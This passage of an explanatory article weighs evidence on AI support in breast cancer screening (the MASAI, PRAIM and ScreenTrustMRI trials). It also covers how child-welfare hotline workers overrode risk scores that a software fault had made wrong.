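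More than half of the extra cancers in the adjusted figures were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have become dangerous. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so it can't show whether fewer cancers went undetected. Staff of Vara, the company that makes the software, co-wrote the paper.

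### A randomised trial in Swedish screening

The Swedish MASAI trial does report interval cancers. It is also stronger evidence than PRAIM because it randomly assigned women in the national screening programme to screening with or without AI, whereas PRAIM only observed what radiologists chose to do.

MASAI used a program called Transpara, which scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

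*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, with two years of follow-up. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The counts in the table come from NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer*.

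| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Women screened** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **Interval cancers** | 82 | 93 |
| **All cancers** | 420 | 355 |

NDTV and Lund University both report a 12% reduction in interval cancers. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did so.

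Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding cancers that would probably not have appeared within two years. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even with no reduction in interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen to 338/(338 + 93), or 78.4%. Finding the extra cancers early may help many of these women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives an optimistic interpretation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

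There are some signs that AI helps detect cancers that are hard to see. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity in extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), although Gommers and colleagues present that comparison as descriptive only. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

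A software update can improve performance on the cancers that radiologists already find without improving it on those they miss. *Performance across different versions* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The share of screen-detected cancers given the highest score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which were not detected at screening, the share was 45.0% with the old version and 44.5% with the new one.

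### A different test for women at high risk

Most of the Swiss interval cancers that Subelack and colleagues reviewed left no visible sign on the mammogram. Reading the image more carefully can't help in such cases, but a different test might. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) finds more tumours but takes too many resources to offer to everyone.

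Another Swedish randomised trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to identify women who should be considered for supplemental MRI. Hall (2026) describes the results in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*. The software estimated cancer risk for women with normal mammograms and identified 1,315 at high risk, some of whom had an MRI scan. The researchers followed the high-risk women for 27 months and counted interval cancers, invasive cancers over 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. The rate of these cancers was 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without.

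These rates correspond to about 3 women and 18 women, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The trial compared MRI with no MRI among women the AI had already selected, so it supports scanning those women but doesn't show that the AI selects better than another method, such as choosing women with dense breasts. A hospital would also need to know how many false alarms the scans caused. Still, the design suits cases that are hard for both radiologists and AI, because the software only has to identify women for whom a normal mammogram is less reassuring, rather than find the cancer itself.

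### Overrides when the score is wrong

Letting a system sort cases is safer if people notice when it is wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study this in a real service. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the decisions of hotline workers who receive reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which to investigate. Since August 2016, a program had given them a risk score from 1 to 20, which estimated how likely a child was to be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or higher, the program marked the case as a mandatory investigation, which a worker could decline only with a supervisor's approval.

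The fault made some database searches wrongly return zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The researchers recalculated the scores the program should have displayed, and most were the same as or close to the scores workers saw.

The workers took the scores into account. Among cases that should have been mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the program to 71% afterwards, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they didn't follow the scores blindly. They investigated 66% of all the cases marked mandatory and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake.

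They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. These seem to have been good decisions, because after investigation more than half of the underestimated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers therefore caught many underestimates but still investigated most of the families that the program had wrongly marked. They may have considered an unnecessary investigation a smaller mistake than leaving a child in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges that found a different pattern. When a calculation error made a sentencing recommendation too harsh, the judges tended to discount it, but they were more likely to follow one that was too lenient for a violent offence. So people may be more likely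 to accept errors in one direction than in the other.

The circumstances in Allegheny County favoured the workers. They had heard the call and could still open the correct records, so they had information that the faulty program lacked. They had also learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The workers didn't need to notice an error, because a worker who found a call alarming could have acted on it whatever the score.

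The study also counts a score as wrong only if it differs from what the program would have displayed without the fault. If the program misjudged an unusual family even with the right data, the study treats that score as correct. It therefore provides little evidence about errors on rare cases, where the expert may have no better information than the system.

PRAIM provides later evidence on overrides by radiologists who had the same images as the system. They rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 warnings they saw (52%). Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected warnings were correct, because finding out requires two to three years of follow-up. Of the warnings they accepted, 19% led to a cancer diagnosis. If 5% of the rejected warnings were correct, radiologists dismissed about 58 cancers.
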